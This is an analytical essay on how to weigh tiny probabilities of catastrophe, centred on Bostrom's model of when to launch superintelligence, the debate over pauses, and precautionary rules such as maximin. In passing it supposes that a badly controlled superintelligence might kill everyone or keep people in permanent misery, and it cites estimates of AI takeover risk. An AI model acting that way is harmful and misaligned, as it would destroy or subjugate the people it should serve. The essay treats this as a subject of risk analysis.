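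In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

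A chain of trades shows why it is hard to avoid preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a certain but smaller one. The chain starts with the certainty of saving one life. Each trade multiplies the number of lives that could be saved by ten and reduces the chance of saving them to 99 per cent of its previous value, so the first trade offers a 99 per cent chance of saving ten lives. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 2,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is less than 1 in 500 million. Someone who accepts every trade, and accepts that if A is better than B and B is better than C then A is better than C, must prefer that remote chance to the certainty of saving one life. To avoid this conclusion, they must refuse one of the trades or deny that "better than" works this way.

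Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, thinks the reckless answer, fanaticism, is the least bad option. One problem with rejecting it, he argues, is that our choices would have to depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. One popular way of avoiding fanaticism holds that additional good counts for less the more good the world already contains. The value of a new vaccine would then depend on how many people have ever lived and how well their lives went. But Wilkinson's argument shows only that the alternatives have problems too, and someone who finds fanaticism worse than this strange dependence on the past can still reject it.

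How much of this matters for a real technology depends on how small the probabilities are. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that larger possible disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. It replies that fanaticism is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". It adds that rough, contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that they are unavoidable because doing nothing is also a choice. This reply holds for the first version of the four-outcome example, where the probability is one in a thousand, since people buy insurance against less likely events. But a large claimed probability can still be poorly supported.

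### Catastrophes nobody can learn about in advance

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that weak evidence about extreme disasters should make people more worried about them. His central result in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the "dismal theorem", concerns fat-tailed probability distributions, in which the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme.

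In his model, people want to know how rich or poor they will be in the distant future. They must use a limited number of observations to estimate how widely the possible outcomes vary. If they knew the spread and the outcomes followed a bell curve, they could safely ignore the extremes. But they have to allow for the true spread being much wider than their observations suggest. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a curve that looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. More data makes the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them thin, because the data don't include disasters outside past experience.

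Weitzman then asks how much people should be willing to give up today for one extra unit of consumption in the future:

E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

Here y is the logarithm of consumption growth, and f(y) is its probability density. The number β reflects how much people discount the future, and η reflects how much more an extra unit of consumption is worth to people as they become poorer. As y falls and consumption approaches zero, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. If f(y) has a fat tail, it shrinks more slowly than e^(−ηy) grows, so their product keeps growing and the total is infinite, which, taken literally, would justify any sacrifice today.

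Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally. He points out that setting a limit on how bad things can get removes it, but the answer then depends on the limit. In one of his examples, civilisation has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending, and its survival is worth 1,000 times a person's consumption. People should then give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to remove the risk. The same formula gives 33 per cent if survival is worth only 100 times consumption, which is roughly how economists value an individual life, and no study could show which value is right.

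Nordhaus (2009) agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the choice of probability distribution matters, but replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In another paper on extreme events, he explained that an infinite expected loss requires both fat tails and unlimited exposure to loss. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars. He had already conceded that he didn't know how much extra caution the theorem justified, and that proposed remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, might have fat tails too.

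Nordhaus's reply is effective against the argument that the expected loss is infinite. If only living people count, a technology can kill at most about eight billion of them, so the loss is limited. The reply is less effective against Weitzman's practical complaint that analysts often drop extreme outcomes because the probabilities are speculative, which in effect sets those probabilities to zero. Dropping the last row of the four-outcome table would reduce expected deaths from 8.1 million to about 100,000, so the analyst's choice of which outcomes to count would decide the question.

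Weitzman thinks some frightening scenarios should be treated differently from others. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past impacts to estimate that the risk from large asteroids is very small, but nobody has observed a planet absorb so much greenhouse gas so quickly. His other examples include biotechnology, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". In 2009 he felt that none was as serious as climate change, but said this was perhaps little more than intuition.

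### When the calculation is wrong

Experts do sometimes give a disaster a very small probability, or declare it impossible. In 1942 Edward Teller warned the physicists planning the atomic bomb that it might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the reaction might then spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it could not. The best-known calculation is in a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The loss was always greater, even when they exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts. They didn't give a probability, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

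Writers often quote three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that an atomic bomb would destroy the earth. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, the head of the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. In her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had exceeded roughly that figure, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. This is weak evidence because it is a single second-hand account, published some 17 years after the discussions of the risk. In his own 1956 memoir, Compton recalled a demand for a firm conclusion that the bombs could not ignite the air or the sea, but he mentioned no number. The physicist Hans Bethe later insisted that ignition was impossible.

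If Compton did set such a limit, it was fairly strict in terms of expected deaths. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so a chance of three in a million meant some 7,000 expected deaths, during a war that was killing millions every year. But such a limit protects people only if the calculation is reliable.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very small calculated risks deserve suspicion. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The actual probability also has to include the possibility that it isn't:

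P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the reported risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

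Serious errors are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The scientists understood the underlying theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

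Particle physics offers a closer parallel to the atmospheric calculation. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of the same. One influential analysis used an argument of around 30 steps to put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, Ord and colleagues calculate, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong. The argument did contain a flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. Part of the evidence for safety was that the Earth had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion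 per year, though it depended on a complicated model of how planets form.

If a moderate risk estimate is wrong, the true risk could be higher or lower, but when the estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower. Another objection is that nobody can prove beyond all possibility of error that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. That reply doesn't apply to a technology with a known route to catastrophe.

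Several independent arguments for safety are more reliable than one, because they are unlikely all to fail together. In 2008, Giddings and Mangano used three arguments to assess whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might create dangerous black holes. First, such black holes should evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown them to be harmless. Third, if both arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars would show that black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even three good arguments can't justify that much confidence, because the chance that all of them are mistaken is surely larger.

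The correction also has a weakness, because it requires someone to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that few people would claim to have much idea of that chance for the Large Hadron Collider. They can show that a reported risk of one in a billion is too confident, but their replacement estimate is partly a guess.

Suppose the developer of the four-outcome technology submits an analysis that puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion, or eight expected deaths. If reviewers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if it is, they should expect about 80,000 deaths instead. They would still approve the technology, since it saves 5 million lives. But if they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of extinction if it is, the overall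 risk is back to 0.1 per cent and they should reject the technology.

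## The case for going ahead because delay costs lives

Refusing to develop a dangerous technology is also dangerous if people are already dying of something it could cure. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. If a technology could prevent most of those deaths, tens of millions of people would die for each year it was delayed.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this argument to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. He hopes it would cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die of the disease otherwise. Critics often compare building it to Russian roulette.

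Bostrom is an unexpected source for this argument because he spent much of his career warning that AI might cause human extinction, and he still thinks it might. In this paper, however, he adopts a person-affecting view, under which the only effects that matter are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, so at that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

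(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The general version also takes account of how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m is the yearly probability of dying and q is the quality of life, with the subscript 0 for life before superintelligence and 1 for life after it. When yearly mortality is constant, life expectancy is 1/m, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If superintelligence only extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

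The 97 per cent limit assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. In later versions of the model, Bostrom lets people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before. Forty years of life expectancy are then worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 years about 33, so the limit falls to 44 per cent.

It also depends on how people feel about gambling with their lives. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die immediately or live twice as long. He represents this caution with a standard formula in which extra years count for less the more years a person already has:

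U(L) = L^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

L is length of life, and a higher γ means more caution. Bostrom takes a γ of 0.26 from research in health economics. Without discounting, this lowers the limit only to 93 per cent. But a person with that γ would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, which seems reckless. Someone who would accept no more than a 7 per cent chance of death for the same reward has a γ of about 0.9, which gives a limit of 30 per cent.

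The surgery comparison also leaves out a moral difficulty, because a patient bears both the risk and the benefit of an operation, while a launch might kill some people and help others. Bostrom says that x can also stand for the share of the population expected to die. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 per cent of people, about 7.8 billion, and give the remaining 240 million 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the launch would pass his test, even though a government that went ahead would be killing most people to lengthen the lives of the rest.

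### How long to wait

Never launching and launching today are not the only options. People could wait while researchers make the technology safer, although some of those waiting would die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the initial risk of catastrophe, p₀, falls by a fixed proportion each year. If r is the continuous rate of that fall, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

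If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. The formula gives the following delays when remaining life expectancy is 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. A fall of 10 per cent a year reduces a 50 per cent risk to 45 per cent after one year.

| Initial risk of killing everyone | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
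|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom concludes that long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses at an intermediate pace. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, while waiting through very slow progress does little to reduce the risk and people keep dying in the meantime.

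The danger can still be large after a modest delay. According to the same formula, people should launch as soon as the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, that level is about 19 per cent, whether the risk started at 20 per cent or 80. In the third row of the table, someone who follows the model therefore waits nine years and then accepts a nearly one in five chance that everyone dies.

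That 19 per cent comes partly from a simplification. A constant yearly mortality of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 200 million people die each year, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will probably survive the next decade. At the present death rate of about 0.8 per cent a year, the threshold for launching would be about 6 per cent. That threshold would rise as today's population aged, but the model still overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

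Discounting has mixed effects on timing. In the example where the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, a 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the distant benefits of success count for less. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the best delay shrinks to 6.7 years. Even if life would be infinitely better, the best delay would be about three and a half years, because people would still want to improve their chances of living to enjoy it.

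### Reaching capability quickly and then pausing

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety work once superintelligence exists. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. After that, they can run the real system in a confined setting, probe its behaviour and use its abilities to help with their work. In Bostrom's model, the risk falls very quickly for the first weeks or months, then fairly quickly for about a year, then moderately for several years, and very slowly after that.

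With this schedule, the best plan in many scenarios is to pause for a few months or years between building the system and deploying it widely. If people can also control how soon they build it, it is often best to hurry and then pause, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if the capability would normally arrive in five years, the best launch date can be as little as 1.3 years away.

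The conclusion follows largely from the assumed schedule. Nobody has yet done safety work on a superintelligence, so nobody knows whether having one would bring such a burst of progress. If the most important advances are slow theoretical ones that researchers must make beforehand, hurrying would sacrifice them. A confined superintelligence might also be dangerous to study. Bostrom partly allows for this with a version in which yearly mortality doubles once the capability exists, because near-superintelligent systems might help people make bioweapons or provoke a war. These dangers shorten the best pause, since the world becomes less safe while it waits.

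Researchers will not know the exact risk, so Bostrom also models a series of safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk of causing catastrophe. One with a 95 per cent risk will nearly always fail, but one with a 20 per cent risk will pass four times out of five, and one with a 10 per cent risk nine times out of ten. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 20 per cent risk from a 10 per cent risk. Decision-makers should then launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date. Bostrom points out that this works only if they are willing to let the results change their plans.

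The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so he thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner.

One might object that a person who has lived 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more. Bostrom replies that old age seems unattractive because of the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value another thousand years.

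### Lifespans that nobody has observed

The figure of 1,400 years is an assumption about what medicine could do, and IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that Bostrom presents no clinical evidence for it. In a November 2026 interview he called 1,200 to 1,400 years perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". The estimate is conservative in assuming that people would keep dying from accidents and infections at the present rate, but not in assuming that ageing will stop increasing the risk of death, which has never happened in any human population.

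The limit on acceptable risk stays high even if the 1,400-year figure is doubtful. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that a successful superintelligence would give people 1,400 years, and that otherwise it would give them 60. The average is 194 years, and the limit is still 79 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the limit is 46 per cent. But a large enough outcome can dominate an expected value even when it is very unlikely. A tiny chance of extinction dominated the earlier calculation of harms in this way, and an unlikely benefit dominates this one. No experiment can yet establish how unlikely that benefit is.

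The argument also depends on how soon deaths would fall. In the model, mortality falls as soon as the launch succeeds. But Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. A superintelligence might shorten the trials, but it would still have to get treatments to eight billion people, many of whom lack basic health care.

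Medicine may also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom considers this possibility but doesn't estimate how likely it is. In his example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching, because no more people would die in that time than die in ten years now. He also runs a version in which mortality drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the capability exists. The best pauses become longer, though not dramatically so with a 3 per cent discount rate.

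The prospect of even a smaller improvement in medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but a weak reason never to launch. If ordinary medicine tripled remaining life expectancy to 120 years, the formula's best delay in the 50 per cent example would rise from nine years to 19, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the choice were between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk would fall only from 97 per cent to 91 per cent.

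Bostrom agreed with readers who raised this point that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing and preserving the dead, would lengthen the optimal delay. He added that weaker AI might speed up such progress, which he sees as another reason to pause late rather than early.

His formula also works only if life after the launch is worth living. If a badly controlled superintelligence, or the few people who controlled it, kept everyone else in permanent misery, the outcome would be worse than death and the calculation would have to include it. But Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case a chance of building one above his limits could be acceptable.

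### Wealth as well as years

Superintelligence might also make people much richer, and economists have asked how much risk that would justify. In Bostrom's summary of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer.

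Suppose that AI will either kill everyone at once or make them permanently richer, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. This gamble is simpler than Jones's own model, and the factor of six is invented.

| Value of an extra pound once consumption has doubled | Highest acceptable risk if people become 10 times richer | Highest acceptable risk if people become 100 times richer |
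|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 60% | 94% |
| Half as much | 28% | 43% |
| A quarter as much | 13% | 14% |

In the last row, becoming 100 times richer justifies barely more risk than becoming ten times richer, because people soon have nearly everything useful that money can buy and so have little reason to risk their lives for more.

An extra year of life gives a person another whole year of consumption, while a higher income adds luxuries to a year she would have had anyway. Jones finds that the planner can accept a much larger total risk if AI also reduces mortality. The case for speed therefore depends mainly on the prospect of medical advances, and is much weaker for an AI that would only raise incomes.

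Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) gives a different reason to move quickly. On Bostrom's account, it suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. People care more about safety as they become richer, so faster growth could shorten this period and improve the long-run chance of survival, even if it raises near-term risk.

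This argument works best for dangers that last as long as the world stays in a certain state, such as the yearly risk of nuclear war, because moving faster shortens the time spent in that state. It works less well for dangers that come from taking a particular step badly. If superintelligence would kill everyone unless its builders knew how to control it, building it sooner gives them less time to learn how, and if they fail, humanity never becomes rich enough to benefit.

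### People who do not yet exist

Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choices, which makes extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom has often written from this view, and his *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that even very long delays can in theory be the best choice if they lower existential risk.

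Suppose civilisation could last for 100 million years if it survives the arrival of superintelligence. A century's delay would take away one millionth of that future. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. On the person-affecting view, the same delay would be a disaster, because nearly everyone now alive would die before it ended.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) shows the same conflict with less extreme numbers. If other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year and the risk from AI falls by 10 per cent a year, humanity is most likely to survive if people wait until the risk from AI is just under 1 per cent. Someone concerned only with their own survival would accept more risk from AI, because they could die of any cause while waiting. At Bostrom's figure of 2.5 per cent a year for personal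 mortality, they would launch when the risk from AI is about 19 per cent. If that risk starts at 50 per cent, they would wait about nine years. The best wait for humanity would be about 38 years, during which more than two billion people would die.

Most people probably care about both people alive today and future generations. One early reader of Bostrom's paper suggested assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the same example, that sacrifice allows a delay of almost 20 years instead of nine and lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 19 per cent to 6 per cent. People who give future generations even a little weight therefore have a strong reason to wait longer than Bostrom's model implies.

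The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for excluding those generations. He recalls Bostrom's claim in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and that he measures people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences. Häggström expects that ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would reject even 1 per cent and find the question absurd. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom's own coin-toss example suggests that people are more cautious about such gambles than Bostrom's basic model assumes.

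His harshest charge is that Bostrom can use the paper to promote a bold conclusion and then retreat to a modest one. If critics attack the case for haste, Bostrom can say he was only working out what follows from one ethical assumption.

Bostrom in effect gave this answer when he told commenters that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex ethical position, and that it helps to analyse the parts separately. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. He accepted that parents' wish for their children to outlive them favours a later launch, but replied that children who want more time with their parents have a reason to prefer an earlier one. He planned a second analysis from the impersonal point of view, but set it aside and said he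 might never do it.

Studying one ethical view at a time is a reasonable method, and the paper says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But it also condenses its findings into a slogan about what to do. Someone who acted on the slogan would be relying on an incomplete analysis, and the missing part would probably favour a longer wait. Bostrom's reply about governments doesn't solve this problem, since a government can give future people some weight, even if less than it gives its present citizens.

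### Whether a pause would end

All these calculations assume that people who decide to wait will eventually launch. A pause that never ended could deprive present people of the cure for ageing and future people of everything else superintelligence might bring. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that this is the likely result of pausing now. On this account, AI progress depends on the steady improvement of computer chips and a rapid increase in investment. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", in which funding dries up and only the slow improvement of chips continues.

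Bostrom describes other ways in which a short pause could become permanent. People often care far more about an immediate danger than a distant one. When the launch date arrives they may postpone it, and do the same at the next one, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. A pause could also become permanent without anyone changing their mind. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation may prefer to wait a few decades and then hand the decision to successors who feel the same.

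He thinks competition would probably prevent this where several developers are at a similar stage. A leading company that pauses alone, for example, will start again when a rival catches up. The danger is greater if a single dominant developer or an international body controls the timing, because nobody else could continue the work.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long halt is low because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case he can never get warm again. Her point is persuasive about a permanent halt, since any later generation could lift a ban but nobody could reverse extinction. It is less reassuring to a 75-year-old, for whom a 20-year halt may be as bad as a permanent one.

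The risk that a pause becomes permanent matters more when an immediate launch is less dangerous. In Bostrom's basic model, with an initial risk of 50 per cent falling by 10 per cent a year, launching now gives people an expected 700 years of life, and waiting nine years gives them about 910. If they would have only 40 years under a permanent pause, waiting is still better unless the chance of permanence exceeds about 24 per cent. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best pause lasts only eight months and adds less than a year to life expectancy. Even a one in a thousand chance of permanence would make that pause worse than launching immediately for people now alive.

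Yudkowsky and Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, reject the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* they write that never creating minds smarter than our own would be a great tragedy, but that rushing would destroy the benefits along with everyone who might have enjoyed them. They regard disaster as almost certain if people build superintelligence with present methods. If they are right, the risk exceeds even Bostrom's 97 per cent limit, and his own formula rules out an immediate launch. They disagree with him about launching immediately because they disagree about the size of the risk, and would still do so even if they agreed to count only people now alive.

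The terms of a pause also affect how likely it is to end. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends pauses in which a company resumes training if others do not follow its example. Anthropic announced a limited pause in November 2026. It postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, but continued smaller research projects and moved more staff to safety work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by then.

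## The case for refusing when the worst outcome is catastrophic

In Bostrom's model, a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk of extinction. Many people would refuse such a gamble even if disaster were unlikely or its probability unknown. They usually rely on a version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the threat is real.

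### Weak and strong precaution

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes the appeal of precaution partly to past mistakes. Regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time scientists had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

Governments endorsed a weak version of the precautionary principle in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This rules out only one excuse for doing nothing, so a government that applied the same rule to AI could comply by funding safety research while companies went on building.

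A stronger version came out of a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even when cause and effect are not fully established. It puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity and requires decision-makers to consider every alternative, including not going ahead.

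Proponents must prove safety to some standard short of absolute certainty, but the statement doesn't specify that standard. Toxicologists have one for chemicals. They calculate an acceptable dose for people by dividing a dose that animals tolerated, usually by 100. Nobody has a comparable standard for an AI system more intelligent than its testers. Shifting the burden of proof could still be useful, because a company that must demonstrate safety has a reason to look for dangers, while one that can sell its product until somebody proves harm may prefer not to find them.

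### Giving bad forecasts priority

The German philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that when humanity's existence is at stake, people should give predictions of doom more weight than predictions of success. He called this a "heuristic of fear". One practical reason he gave was that evolution works in small steps and can survive many mistakes, whereas modern technology takes large steps quickly. People often depend on it before they discover its dangers.

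Jonas's main reason was moral. He held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, even though people may gamble with their own money. He allowed a leader to risk everything to save a country from destruction, but not to improve a life that was already tolerable, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. On this view, longer lives and greater wealth can never justify a risk of extinction. But the exception for preventing destruction could apply to AI. If humanity would probably destroy itself without superintelligence, building it would be a rescue attempt, and Jonas's argument would no longer clearly forbid it.

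Critics object that anyone who systematically discounts good news will end up with false beliefs, which eventually do harm too. One reply distinguishes researchers, who want the truth, from regulators, who mainly want to prevent harm. A toxicologist who divides a rat dose by 100 to set a limit for people is allowing a margin for what she doesn't know, not claiming that people are 100 times as sensitive. Jonas's advice is likewise easier to defend as a rule about how to act than as a rule about what to believe.

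### Choosing the least bad worst case

Jonas's rule resembles maximin, a formal rule in decision theory under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They can use maximin under deep uncertainty because it requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities. Bostrom's figures for average remaining life expectancy show how it works.

| Option | If a launch would succeed | If a launch would kill everyone | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
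|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1,400 years | 0 years | 0 years | 40 years |
| Refuse | 40 years | 40 years | 40 years | 1,360 years |

Maximin favours refusing because 40 years is better than none, and it would do so even if success gave people a million years. The last column is for a rival rule, minimax regret, which favours the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what people get and the best they could have got in the same circumstances. It is 1,360 years for refusing a launch that would have succeeded and 40 years for a fatal launch, so minimax regret favours launching.

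Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses probabilities, but they lead to opposite conclusions because only minimax regret counts the benefits lost by refusing. Some philosophers prefer it as a version of the precautionary principle for that reason. Others, including Sven Ove Hansson, reply that precaution means avoiding the worst case. Counting future generations could reverse the conclusion from minimax regret, since extinction would then mean losing far more than 40 years per person.

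Hardly anyone defends maximin for every decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between an option worth 7 or 6 and another worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the option worth 7 or 6, even if the other has a 99 per cent chance of yielding 15. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

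- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above what the safe option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Gardiner thinks the restricted rule matches common sense about buying insurance and fits climate change. *There is no core to precaution* replies that no single rule can capture precaution, and that a set of practices from navigation fits people's intuitions better. That may well be right about precaution in general, but the conditions are still a good way to check whether maximin suits AI.

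### Whether advanced AI meets the conditions

The available probabilities of AI catastrophe are unreliable, because none of the people offering them can derive a figure from past cases. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it wipes out humanity, the news site Common Dreams reports. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, told the broadcaster TVW that the median in a survey of AI researchers was about 10 per cent. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown.

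Some supporters of a ban would deny that the probabilities are unknown. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain, so they could reject superintelligence on an ordinary calculation of expected value, without maximin. People who accept Hinton's range also have an estimate of the probability, which maximin ignores.

The condition about further gains is the most contested. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country might be content with life as it is, but a patient with an incurable disease would not, and such patients die when development is delayed. AI's supporters also hope that superintelligence would deal with climate change and scarcity. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can compensate for them. On that reading, people could care a great deal about a cure for cancer and still refuse to risk extinction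 for it. But this assumes much of what the argument was meant to establish, since supporters of development think the gains can compensate for the risk.

The condition is easier to meet if refusal covers only superintelligence. Doctors could then keep using narrower systems to find drugs, and society would lose only the gains that require superintelligence, though nobody knows how large those are.

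Nearly everyone agrees that extinction is unacceptable, but maximin is useful here only if the safe option's own worst outcome is acceptable. If people refuse superintelligence, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might still end humanity. The worst outcome is then extinction whether or not they build it, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either choice. A defender of refusal has to argue either that extinction without superintelligence is too far-fetched to count or that refusing makes extinction less likely. The second argument relies on probabilities, which maximin ignores.

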